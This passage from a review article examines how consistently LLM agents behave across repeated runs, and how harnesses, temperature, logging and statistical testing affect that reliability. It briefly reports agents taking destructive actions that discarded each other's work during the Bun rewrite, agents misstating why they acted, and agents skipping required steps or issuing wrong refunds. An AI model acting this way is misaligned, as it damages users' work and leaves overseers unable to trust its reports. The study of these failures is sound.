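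In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times each on 200 questions that required facts from several articles. When a model used at most two different sequences of actions across its ten runs on a question, it was right 82% to 87% of the time, depending on the model. When it used four or more, it was right 41% to 65% of the time.

Hard questions can cause both variation and errors, so Mehta also compared questions of similar difficulty. Among the easy ones, the gap shrank to between 7 and 17 percentage points for three models and disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Much of the original gap therefore reflects question difficulty. Vague requests also increase variation. On tasks such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", Yagubyan's argument score averaged 0.52, compared with 0.72 on clearer tasks.

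Yagubyan found that 60% of first differences between runs appeared in the first two tool calls, and recommends comparing those calls with a reference run to catch unreliable runs early. Mehta's results give less reason to trust this early check. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, disagreement between runs at the second action identified the one it got wrong only 49% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best measures based on complete runs were right 62% to 78% of the time.

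### Steady and wrong, varied and right

The table shows how Mehta's questions divide for two of the models. "Steady" means at most two different sequences of actions in ten runs, "varied" means at least four, and "right" means the model's most common answer was correct. The remaining questions had exactly three sequences.

| Share of questions | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Steady and right | 67.5% | 25.0% |
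| Steady and wrong | 10.0% | 5.5% |
| Varied and right | 10.5% | 38.0% |
| Varied and wrong | 5.5% | 14.0% |

Llama most often varied between runs but was right. Of Claude's errors, 61% were on questions where it was steady, compared with 25% of Llama's. An engineer who looked for Claude's errors only where its runs differed would miss most of them. Some of these errors arose because the marking software rejected answers such as "Pasek and Paul" when it expected "Pasek & Paul".

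In *ARIA*, Azevedo, Lima and Faria (2026) describe agents that test a car's infotainment screen by tapping through its menus. They ran six tests five times each. One test required changing the language, which a fault made impossible. The runs took different routes, with the number of model calls varying widely around an average of 67, but this was harmless because all five reported the fault. The verdicts themselves varied in the longest test, which involved a Wi-Fi setting that worked properly. One run correctly passed it, two reported a fault that didn't exist, and two ended without a verdict.

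### Lowering the temperature

Mehta tested the effect of deliberately reducing variation by changing the temperature on 20 questions, with five runs at each setting. Lowering it from 0.7 to zero reduced Claude's average number of distinct action sequences per question from 1.7 to 1.0, but its accuracy stayed at 85%. Gemini 3 Pro went from 2.2 sequences to 1.0, and its accuracy stayed at 75%. The sample is small, but both agents made just as many errors when they repeated the same actions in every run of a question.

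Lowering the temperature can also make an agent worse. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs in which three open models tried to fix 500 real software faults, using two harnesses. With one harness, DeepSWE-preview fixed 31.4% of the faults at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. With the other, its rate fell from 34.4% to 19.2%. Devstral-2 showed no significant difference with the first harness, fixing 63.5% at temperature 0.2 and 63.8% at temperature 0.

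Temperature zero also did not make the overall scores more stable. With the first harness, two DeepSWE-preview runs typically first differed at token 56 instead of token 5, still very early in runs thousands of tokens long. Across all the set-ups, an agent's best and worst scores in ten rounds of the 500 tasks differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and temperature zero never narrowed the typical spread.

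Reducing variation can also remove a useful warning of errors. Mehta accepted an answer only when three runs agreed. Claude's accuracy rose from 81.5% to 87.8%, but it answered only 62% of the questions. A harness could pass the rest to a person. GPT-5 and Llama gained more, while Gemini gained only about one point. If an agent gave the same answer to a question in every run, its wrong answers would pass this filter too.

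### A harness designed for repeatability

Engineers can also reduce variation by limiting the agent's choices. *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (Dhage, 2026) tested this on two invented tasks. In one, the agent estimated expected losses on 12 loans, 4 of which had invalid data. In the other, it classified 10 contract clauses using keyword rules. Both tasks had four steps in a fixed order: load the data, validate it, calculate or classify, and write a report.

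Two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-27B, did each task 100 times in each of three setups. The plain agent called tools freely. The first harness added a state graph with one permitted tool at each step, checks on each tool's output, and a limited number of retries. The final harness also made the model write a plan in a fixed format before it used any tool. Code rejected any plan that didn't match the graph and prompted the model for another, up to twice.

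Dhage measured repeatability as the share of runs whose complete record exactly matched the most common record.

| Task and model | Plain agent | First harness | Final harness, with a plan schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, Qwen | 91% | 93% | 98% |
| Contracts, Qwen | 79% | 68% | 100% |
| Loans, Gemma | 42% | 55% | 100% |
| Contracts, Gemma | 56% | 38% | 100% |

The first harness significantly raised repeatability for Gemma on the loans, lowered it for both models on the contracts, and made no clear difference for Qwen on the loans. Dhage traced this pattern to the wording of the plans. In the first two arrangements, the model wrote its plan in its own words, and the record included that text. A plan might contain "load_document" in one run and "Load Document" in another, which was enough to make the records differ. Even without the harness, successful runs used the same tools in nearly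 the same order and produced nearly the same outputs.

The high scores in the last column are weak evidence that the agents behaved differently. Once a plan passed the check, the software logged a standard version instead of the model's own text. Dhage acknowledges that this removes differences in wording "mechanically". The graph also allowed only one order of steps and one tool for each step, so every plan that passed was the same plan, and ordinary code could have written it. A fairer test would leave the plan's wording out of the comparison for all three arrangements.

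The experiment also left little room for errors to fall, because the agents already succeeded in 97% to 100% of runs before Dhage added the plan schema. Even a rise from 97 to 100 successes in 100 runs would be weak evidence of fewer errors. If three failures were randomly distributed between two groups of 100 runs, all three would be in the same group about a quarter of the time.

The paper's abstract gives the final repeatability as 100% in all four cases, but its results table gives 98% for Qwen on the loans. In two of those runs, Qwen never called a required tool, despite the retries. It had failed in the same way about as often without the plan schema, so the schema didn't remove these errors.

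The final harness used 15% to 17% fewer tokens than the plain agent in every case, and 2% to 5% more than the first harness. With the final harness, Qwen's typical run was 14% faster than with the plain agent on the loans and 25% faster on the contracts, while Gemma's was 47% and 41% slower. Dhage suspects that Gemma was slower because it had more plans rejected, but didn't count the rejections. Extra plans would also have used more tokens, and Gemma's token use rose only slightly more than Qwen's, so the cause is uncertain. The timings are also less reliable than the token counts because an outside service relayed all the requests.

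Both tasks had one correct path that the engineer knew in advance, so the results can't show how the same harness would affect an agent that must choose each step based on what it has just found, such as one looking for a bug in a program.

### Failures that recur on every run

Reducing variation can correct failures only on tasks that the system sometimes gets right. In *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents*, Khurana (2026) measured how many such failures remained in a system whose agents plan, write and check data-processing code. The system answered 100 database questions three times with each of three models, at temperature zero. The last column of the table assumes that an engineer could make every question with mixed results pass.

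| Model | Passed all three runs | Failed all three runs | Mixed results | Average score | Score if all mixed questions passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65 | 28 | 7 | 69.3% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 49 | 29 | 22 | 61.3% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 38 | 41 | 21 | 52.3% | 59% |

Claude failed about 31 questions in an average run, and 28 of those failed in every run. Removing all the variation in the best possible way would therefore raise its score by less than three points. Making the runs repeatable would gain less, because Claude's three runs scored 68%, 70% and 70%, and repeating any one of them exactly would give the same score again.

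Three failed runs don't prove that the agent will always fail a question. An agent that answers a question correctly 30% of the time would still get it wrong in all three runs about a third of the time. Some of the 28 may therefore be intermittent failures, and finding them would take more runs. Khurana nevertheless concludes that most of the remaining failures need changes to the system's design.

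One such change came from another set of tests on the same system. Scientific data files often use a number such as 9999.99 to mark a missing measurement, and the agents' code had included these numbers in its calculations. This caused 18 failures, which Khurana eliminated by adding a cleaning step to the template the agents use to write code. Repeating the original calculation more consistently would have produced the same wrong averages.

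### Uses that need the same path each time

Some procedures require specific steps as well as a correct outcome. If a bank must check a sanctions list before each payment, an agent that skips the check has broken the procedure even if the payment was legitimate. Comparing final decisions wouldn't reveal the skipped check.

*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) shows that an agent can reach the same decision in repeated runs while taking different steps. Claude Sonnet 4 handled 50 invented data problems three times each. It reached the same decision in all three runs in 84% of cases, but called its tools in the same order in only 26%. One case involved a trade with a negative price. All three runs decided to quarantine the record, but only the first called the tool that refers a case to a person. If the procedure required a referral, two of the three runs would have violated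 it.

The reverse also happened in a separate task on suspicious transactions, where GPT-OSS 20B used the same tools in the same order in all eight runs of three cases, but its decisions differed between runs. An engineer therefore has to compare both tool order and decisions. Perfect agreement can also be meaningless. For example, a Granite model that called no tools scored 100% for repeating its tool order.

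For a required sequence of steps, a state graph can enforce the order without making the agent's wording identical. An audit relies on the log of the original run instead. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, point out that if an auditor reruns a trading agent and gets a different decision, the cause could be sampling, a new model version or a changed input. They argue that firms should record five things for each decision:

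- the inputs, with the time each arrived;
- the agent's stated reasoning;
- the link between each order and the intention behind it;
- the model version and its configuration;
- any approval or change by a person.

None of the studies in the review recorded all five. The review treats the agent's own explanation as a claim to test, because agents sometimes misstate why they acted. The rules it surveys require some record-keeping but don't set a format for agents' records. American brokers must either use storage that can't be overwritten or keep a trail from which they can recreate altered records. The EU's AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but its list of high-risk uses doesn't include algorithmic trading.

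The log also has to contain enough detail. Khatchadourian recommends keeping the arguments and result of every tool call, along with errors and retries. In the original experiment, the software had rewritten some of its logs with empty tool results. Those logs still showed which tools the agent had called, but not whether the evidence supported its decision.

Exact repetition is also useful for regression testing, which checks whether a new version of a program has broken something. Azevedo and colleagues record an agent's taps and replay them on the next version of the infotainment system, so the agent can't cause a difference by choosing another route. A model then judges only the final screen.

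Most other work needs only an acceptable result. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, note that the same request can have several equally good answers, and that a product manager and a technical lead may need different ones. The paper recommends tests that allow legitimate differences but still detect real failures.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Because runs vary, an engineer who changes a prompt may mistake luck for an improvement. For a single task, suppose the old version succeeds with probability *p* and the new one with probability *q*. To have a 90% chance of detecting a drop, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the engineer needs about

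*n* = 8.6 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)²

runs of each version. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% takes about 215 runs of each. If the engineer already knows the old rate precisely, about 100 runs of the new version are enough.

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) also puts the number of runs needed to detect a ten-point drop at about 100 per task. Testing 50 tasks would take 5,000 runs, which would cost $25,000 to $75,000 at $5 to $15 each. Bhardwaj recommends checking the results as they arrive and stopping once the evidence is strong enough, which cut the number of runs by 78% in the paper's experiments. A test that stops without enough evidence should return "inconclusive" instead of a pass or a fail.

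Comparing average scores over a whole benchmark takes fewer rounds, because random differences on individual tasks partly cancel out. If an agent's score has a standard deviation of *σ* points between rounds, detecting a difference of *d* points takes about 15.7 × (*σ*/*d*)² rounds per agent. This gives an 80% chance of detection with a 5% chance of a false alarm in either direction. Bjarnason and colleagues measured a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points. At that level, detecting a two-point difference takes nine rounds of all 500 tasks, or 4,500 runs per agent, and a one-point difference takes 36 rounds. Extra rounds on the same 500 tasks can't show whether the improvement would carry over to other tasks.

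Repeating the same set-up also isn't enough when the change itself is partly random. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) reports on 27 independent series of revisions that models made to their own harnesses. One harness's score had a standard deviation of about 4 points between rounds, but the gain from revision had a standard deviation of about 12 points between series. Detecting an average gain of ten points would take 14 series, five points would take 47, and three points would take 126. Under the paper's main assumptions, testing each finished harness more often would help only a little, because some series produced better revisions than others.

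The number of runs also affects how steady an agent appears. Khatchadourian describes an agent that makes one decision 90% of the time and another 10%. Three runs would all agree 73% of the time, but eight would all agree only 43% of the time. Two agents' agreement rates are therefore comparable only if both had the same number of runs. Even 100 matching runs, as in three of Dhage's four cases, leave some doubt. If 3% of an agent's runs differed, a sample of 100 would still contain no differences about 5% of the time.

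## Do stronger models make these controls unnecessary?

Even a careful comparison of two harnesses may soon be out of date, because its result applies only to the models tested. Some developers argue that elaborate harnesses retain workarounds for old models that limit newer ones. Others argue that reliability depends on the whole system, so a better model alone can't provide it.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites two cases that support the first view. Lance Martin, Gabe Cemaj and Michael Cohen of Anthropic designed a system that separates the model from its harness, because the assumptions built into a harness become outdated. Andrew Qu of Vercel, a web-hosting company, reported that an agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100% when the company cut the agent's tools from 15 to two.

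Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that "no model upgrade compensates for the absence of feedback structure". A model receives only the information the harness gives it, so it can't respond to a failed payment that the harness never reports. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) agree in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that "improving capability does not automatically improve reliability".

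*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) applies the same view to finance. Mike Hsu, a former head of the American agency that supervises national banks, and his colleagues propose that banks record what each agent may do and the evidence that it stays within those limits. The record would cover the model, harness, tools and permissions together, and a model update could make it invalid. An agent that can only read test data poses a different risk from the same agent with access to live accounts, however good its model is.

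The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Separating a model from its harness makes the harness easier to replace, but the agent still has one. According to Zhang, Xu and colleagues, as Anthropic's models improved, the company redesigned parts of Claude Code's harness instead of removing them.

### Reliability and accuracy in 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues tested whether reliability had kept up with accuracy in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted two sets of tasks five times. The first was GAIA, which has 165 questions that call for web searches and work with files. The second was a subset of 26 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks, used because many of the 50 contained errors.

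Twelve measures covered four properties: whether an agent behaves the same way each time, whether it copes with faulty tools and reworded requests, whether its stated confidence predicts its success, and whether it follows the rules. One measure, outcome consistency, is calculated for each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. An agent that fails all five runs also scores 1. Princeton University reports that the most accurate agent on GAIA (79.2%) and the least accurate (12.9%) both had an outcome consistency of 0.84.

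The table shows results for three of the models on the airline tasks. Overall consistency combines outcome consistency with how similar the agent's actions and costs were from run to run.

| Model | Accuracy | Overall consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.84 |

On the GAIA benchmark, GPT-5.5 was 62.8% accurate but scored only 0.61 for consistency. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the detailed results, notes that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability.

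Some of this gap comes from how overall reliability is calculated, which is as the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Robustness was already at least 0.84 for every model, so it had little room to rise. Consistency also falls when an agent reaches the right answer by a different route, which is often harmless. The results come from one harness per set of tasks, and another harness might have given a different pattern.

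Newer models improved on some measures, judging their overall chance of success more accurately and breaking fewer rules. Most models also coped well when the experimenters made tools fail, so a harness may need less code to guide a model through such faults. But rewording a request still lowered many models' accuracy. The most common rule violation in every model was a wrong charge or refund, which the shop's price check is meant to stop.

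Later models haven't closed the gap between succeeding on average and succeeding every time, as GPT-6 Astra's results on Li and colleagues' business tasks show.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but they point out that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. If an agent's average success rate is 90% and its runs are independent, the share of tasks it passes eight times out of eight can be anywhere from 43% to 90%. It is 43% if the agent succeeds 90% of the time on every task, and 90% if it always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth. At an average of 99%, the range narrows to between 92% and 99%, and accuracy alone becomes a good guide to consistency.

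### Changing the harness and keeping the model

Public results suggest that the harness can matter more than the choice between leading models. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite a set of programming tasks on which the top six models scored within 4.9 percentage points of each other in a standard harness. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 9.5 points higher in Claude Code (55.4%) than in the standard harness (45.9%). Different teams built the two harnesses, so we can't tell from this comparison which parts made the difference.

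In their own experiment, Zhang, Xu and colleagues ran three models in three harnesses on 100 real software faults, twice each. The minimal harness had no retries or checks. The improved one shortened the record the model read, simplified the tool descriptions and retried failed tool calls. The full one also had the agent check itself at every step, detected repeated actions, validated outputs and could restore any of the last ten states.

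| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |

Running the same model in a different harness changed its score by 8.5 to 13 points, while scores for different models in the same harness differed by 2.5 to 5 points. A different model scored highest in each harness.

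The differences between models are small partly because the experimenters chose three models that were close together on a leaderboard. A comparison between GPT-5.4 and a model from 2024 would have looked very different. The changes in which model scored highest may also be due to chance. Scaling the typical run-to-run variation reported by Bjarnason and colleagues to 100 tasks and two runs gives a standard deviation of about 3.4 points for the difference between two scores. Most of the gaps between models are no larger than that, but the gains from replacing the minimal harness with the full one are larger.

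The experiment supports the claim that these models still benefited from a better harness, but not Zhang, Xu and colleagues' stronger claim that an agent's response to errors depends on the harness and doesn't improve with the model. Once the harness passes an error message to the model, the response depends on the model. When Jiang and colleagues gave 19 models the same kind of exact feedback, the strongest almost always succeeded and the weakest usually failed.

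### A harness built for a small model

If a harness mainly makes up for a model's weaknesses, one built around a weak model should do little for a strong one. *Adapting the Interface, Not the Model* (Xu, Wen and Li, 2026) provides a good test of this. Its system, Life-Harness, uses GPT-5.5 to study failed runs of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, and to write changes to the harness. The system keeps a change only if it raises Qwen3-4B's success rate on training tasks. The finished harness clarifies the rules for using tools, supplies procedures that worked before, blocks actions certain to fail, and steps in when the agent repeats itself or stops making progress.

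They then used the harness, unchanged, with 17 other open models and three leading commercial ones. Across the 18 open models and seven sets of tasks, it raised the success rate in 116 of 126 combinations. On an eighth set, in which agents operate everyday apps, it raised the success rate for 16 of the 18 models.

| Model | Average without Life-Harness | Average with it | Share of failures removed |
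|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 31.5% | 64.5% | 48% |
| GPT 5.5 | 76.0% | 78.8% | 12% |
| Opus 4.8 | 77.0% | 81.4% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.4% | 78.8% | 14% |

The strong models had fewer failures to fix, and the harness removed a smaller share of them. Many of its measures evidently addressed mistakes that these models rarely make. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the harness raised Qwen3-4B's success rate from 16.5% to 88.1% and Opus 4.8's from 97.2% to 98.1%. Almost all of Qwen3-4B's gain there depended on the part of the harness that interrupts repetition and stalled work.

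The pattern was different on the retail tasks from τ-bench, where Qwen3-4B gained 15 points, Gemini 3.1 Pro 12.5 and Opus 4.8 11.7, but GPT 5.5 gained nothing. A model's general strength therefore wouldn't have predicted how much the harness helped it. A harness built from the strong models' own failures might have helped them more, but Xu and colleagues didn't test this.

Training a model to use tools didn't replace the harness either. Xu and colleagues compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with xLAM-2, a version that another team had trained on tasks similar to τ-bench. On τ-bench, the ordinary Qwen model with Life-Harness scored 7.5 points higher than xLAM-2 without it. Adding the harness also improved xLAM-2.

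### Removing parts of a harness

Vercel's agent improved when the company removed 13 of its 15 tools. Zhang, Xu and colleagues list this case in a table that describes the model as fixed, so the extra tools were a burden for that particular model. The case can't show that a newer model needs fewer tools than an older one. Removing tools is also a form of feedforward control.

A second case does involve an older harness and a newer model. Princeton University's *HAL*, a leaderboard for agents, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on CORE-Bench with Claude Code than with the university's earlier harness. Agents in this test have to reproduce published research results. Corrections to the grading accounted for some of the improvement, and the newer harness isn't necessarily simpler than the earlier one.

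Life-Harness lowered the score in one of its 21 combinations with commercial models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on operating-system tasks fell from 50.0% to 48.6%, a difference small enough that it may be due to chance.

None of these cases compares an older and a newer model, each with and without the same part of the harness. The argument against elaborate harnesses depends on that comparison. A part that helps the older model but hurts the newer one has become a burden. Zhang, Kweon and Han's test of an airline gate came close to this design. The gate helped one Qwen model and made no difference to another.

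### The checks that remained in the Bun rewrite

Most of these experiments use tasks far shorter than the ones agents now complete. By late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a much larger task. Bun, a program for running and building JavaScript software, consisted of about 535,000 lines in the language Zig. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, estimates that a small team would have needed a year to rewrite it. He used an early version of Claude Fable 5 to rewrite it in Rust in 11 days.

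Sumner kept nearly every kind of control. Before translation began, Sumner spent three hours with Claude working out how to express Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote a guide from the discussion. A second document listed how long the program needed to keep each piece of data in memory. Sumner then tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

About two minutes into the full run, the agents began to interfere with each other's work. They ran one command that set aside everyone's unfinished changes, another that brought changes back, and a third that discarded them. Sumner had the instructions changed to forbid such commands and later divided the agents among four separate copies of the project. The agents could translate the files, but they shared a workspace where one agent's reasonable action could damage another's work.

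At least two other agents reviewed each agent's code. The reviewers were also Claude, but they saw only the change, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the change was wrong. In one case, the new code asked a library to close a connection, which the library would do a moment later. Rust freed the connection's memory immediately, so the library would have used memory that had already been freed. The code compiled without an error, but a reviewer caught the bug.

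Sumner writes that after all the files had been translated, reviewed and corrected, "absolutely none of it worked yet". The agents then had to fix the errors reported by the Rust compiler and make Bun's existing tests pass. These tests contain about a million individual checks. They are written in TypeScript, so they could test the Rust version as they had the Zig one. Sumner read the agents' output throughout and, when something went wrong, changed the process that had produced the code instead of correcting the code by hand.

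Willison (2026), a programmer, found the Rust version of Bun in a copy of Claude Code in July and concluded that this version was running on millions of devices.

The task was unusually easy to check because the old program defined the correct behaviour and people had already written the tests. Sumner also works for Anthropic, which makes the model. Because Sumner didn't try the rewrite without the reviewers or the guide, we can't tell how much each contributed. But a developer with one of the strongest models of the time still relied on both.

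One likely reason is that small error rates compound over many files. If each of the 1,448 files independently had a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all were right would be 23%. Stronger models make fewer mistakes per step, but people also give them longer tasks. If a new model makes a tenth as many errors per step but gets tasks ten times as long, its chance of finishing without an error stays about the same.

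### Which results carry over to stronger models

Many of the controlled experiments on constraints and feedback used open models with fewer than 35 billion parameters. Researchers choose such models because they can control how the software runs them and can afford thousands of runs. The tasks were often short, such as a three-room text game, a small program or a school mathematics problem. The results are sound evidence about the models tested, but the effects may be larger or smaller in stronger models.

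A control can work better or worse with a stronger model. Small models lost accuracy when they had to write JSON, but this loss largely disappeared in three newer commercial models. However, a stronger model's errors can be harder to catch. GPT-4o's wrong programs passed the original HumanEval tests far more often than Vicuna-7B's did. Experiments on self-correction show no steady trend with model strength.

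Other conclusions follow from logic or arithmetic, so they remain true for stronger models as long as their assumptions hold. An engineer still needs new measurements to know how much they matter.

| Control | Holds for any model | Needs retesting |
|---|---|---|
| Mask on the answer only | With the same reasoning beforehand, it can't make a permitted answer less likely | Whether the required format changes the reasoning |
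| Tool with no amount field | The model can't enter a wrong amount | How often it would have done so, and how often it needs a different amount |
| Independent retries until a check passes | Wrong answers that pass limit the accuracy of accepted answers | How many of the new model's wrong answers pass |
| Vote over independent samples | A large vote picks the model's most common answer | How often that answer is wrong |
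| Repeatable inference | The same input gives the same output, including any mistake | How often that output is wrong |
| Check before an irreversible action | It can stop an error that a later check could only report | How often it stops errors and how often it blocks good actions |

Results about how a model responds to help most need retesting on stronger models. Lists of valid commands helped two small models win text games, but a stronger model might work out a valid command from the error message alone. Results about written orders also need retesting, since DeepSeek V4 Pro followed a state machine more reliably than the Qwen models did. A gate adds little if the model always follows its orders, but DeepSeek's sample is too small to show that it always will.

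This makes it hard to justify removing a control that guards against rare errors. If the shop runs a new model 300 times without its price check and sees no wrong refunds, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%. At 10,000 refunds a month, that would be 100 wrong payments. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without an error, and the shop would have to repeat them when it changed the model again.
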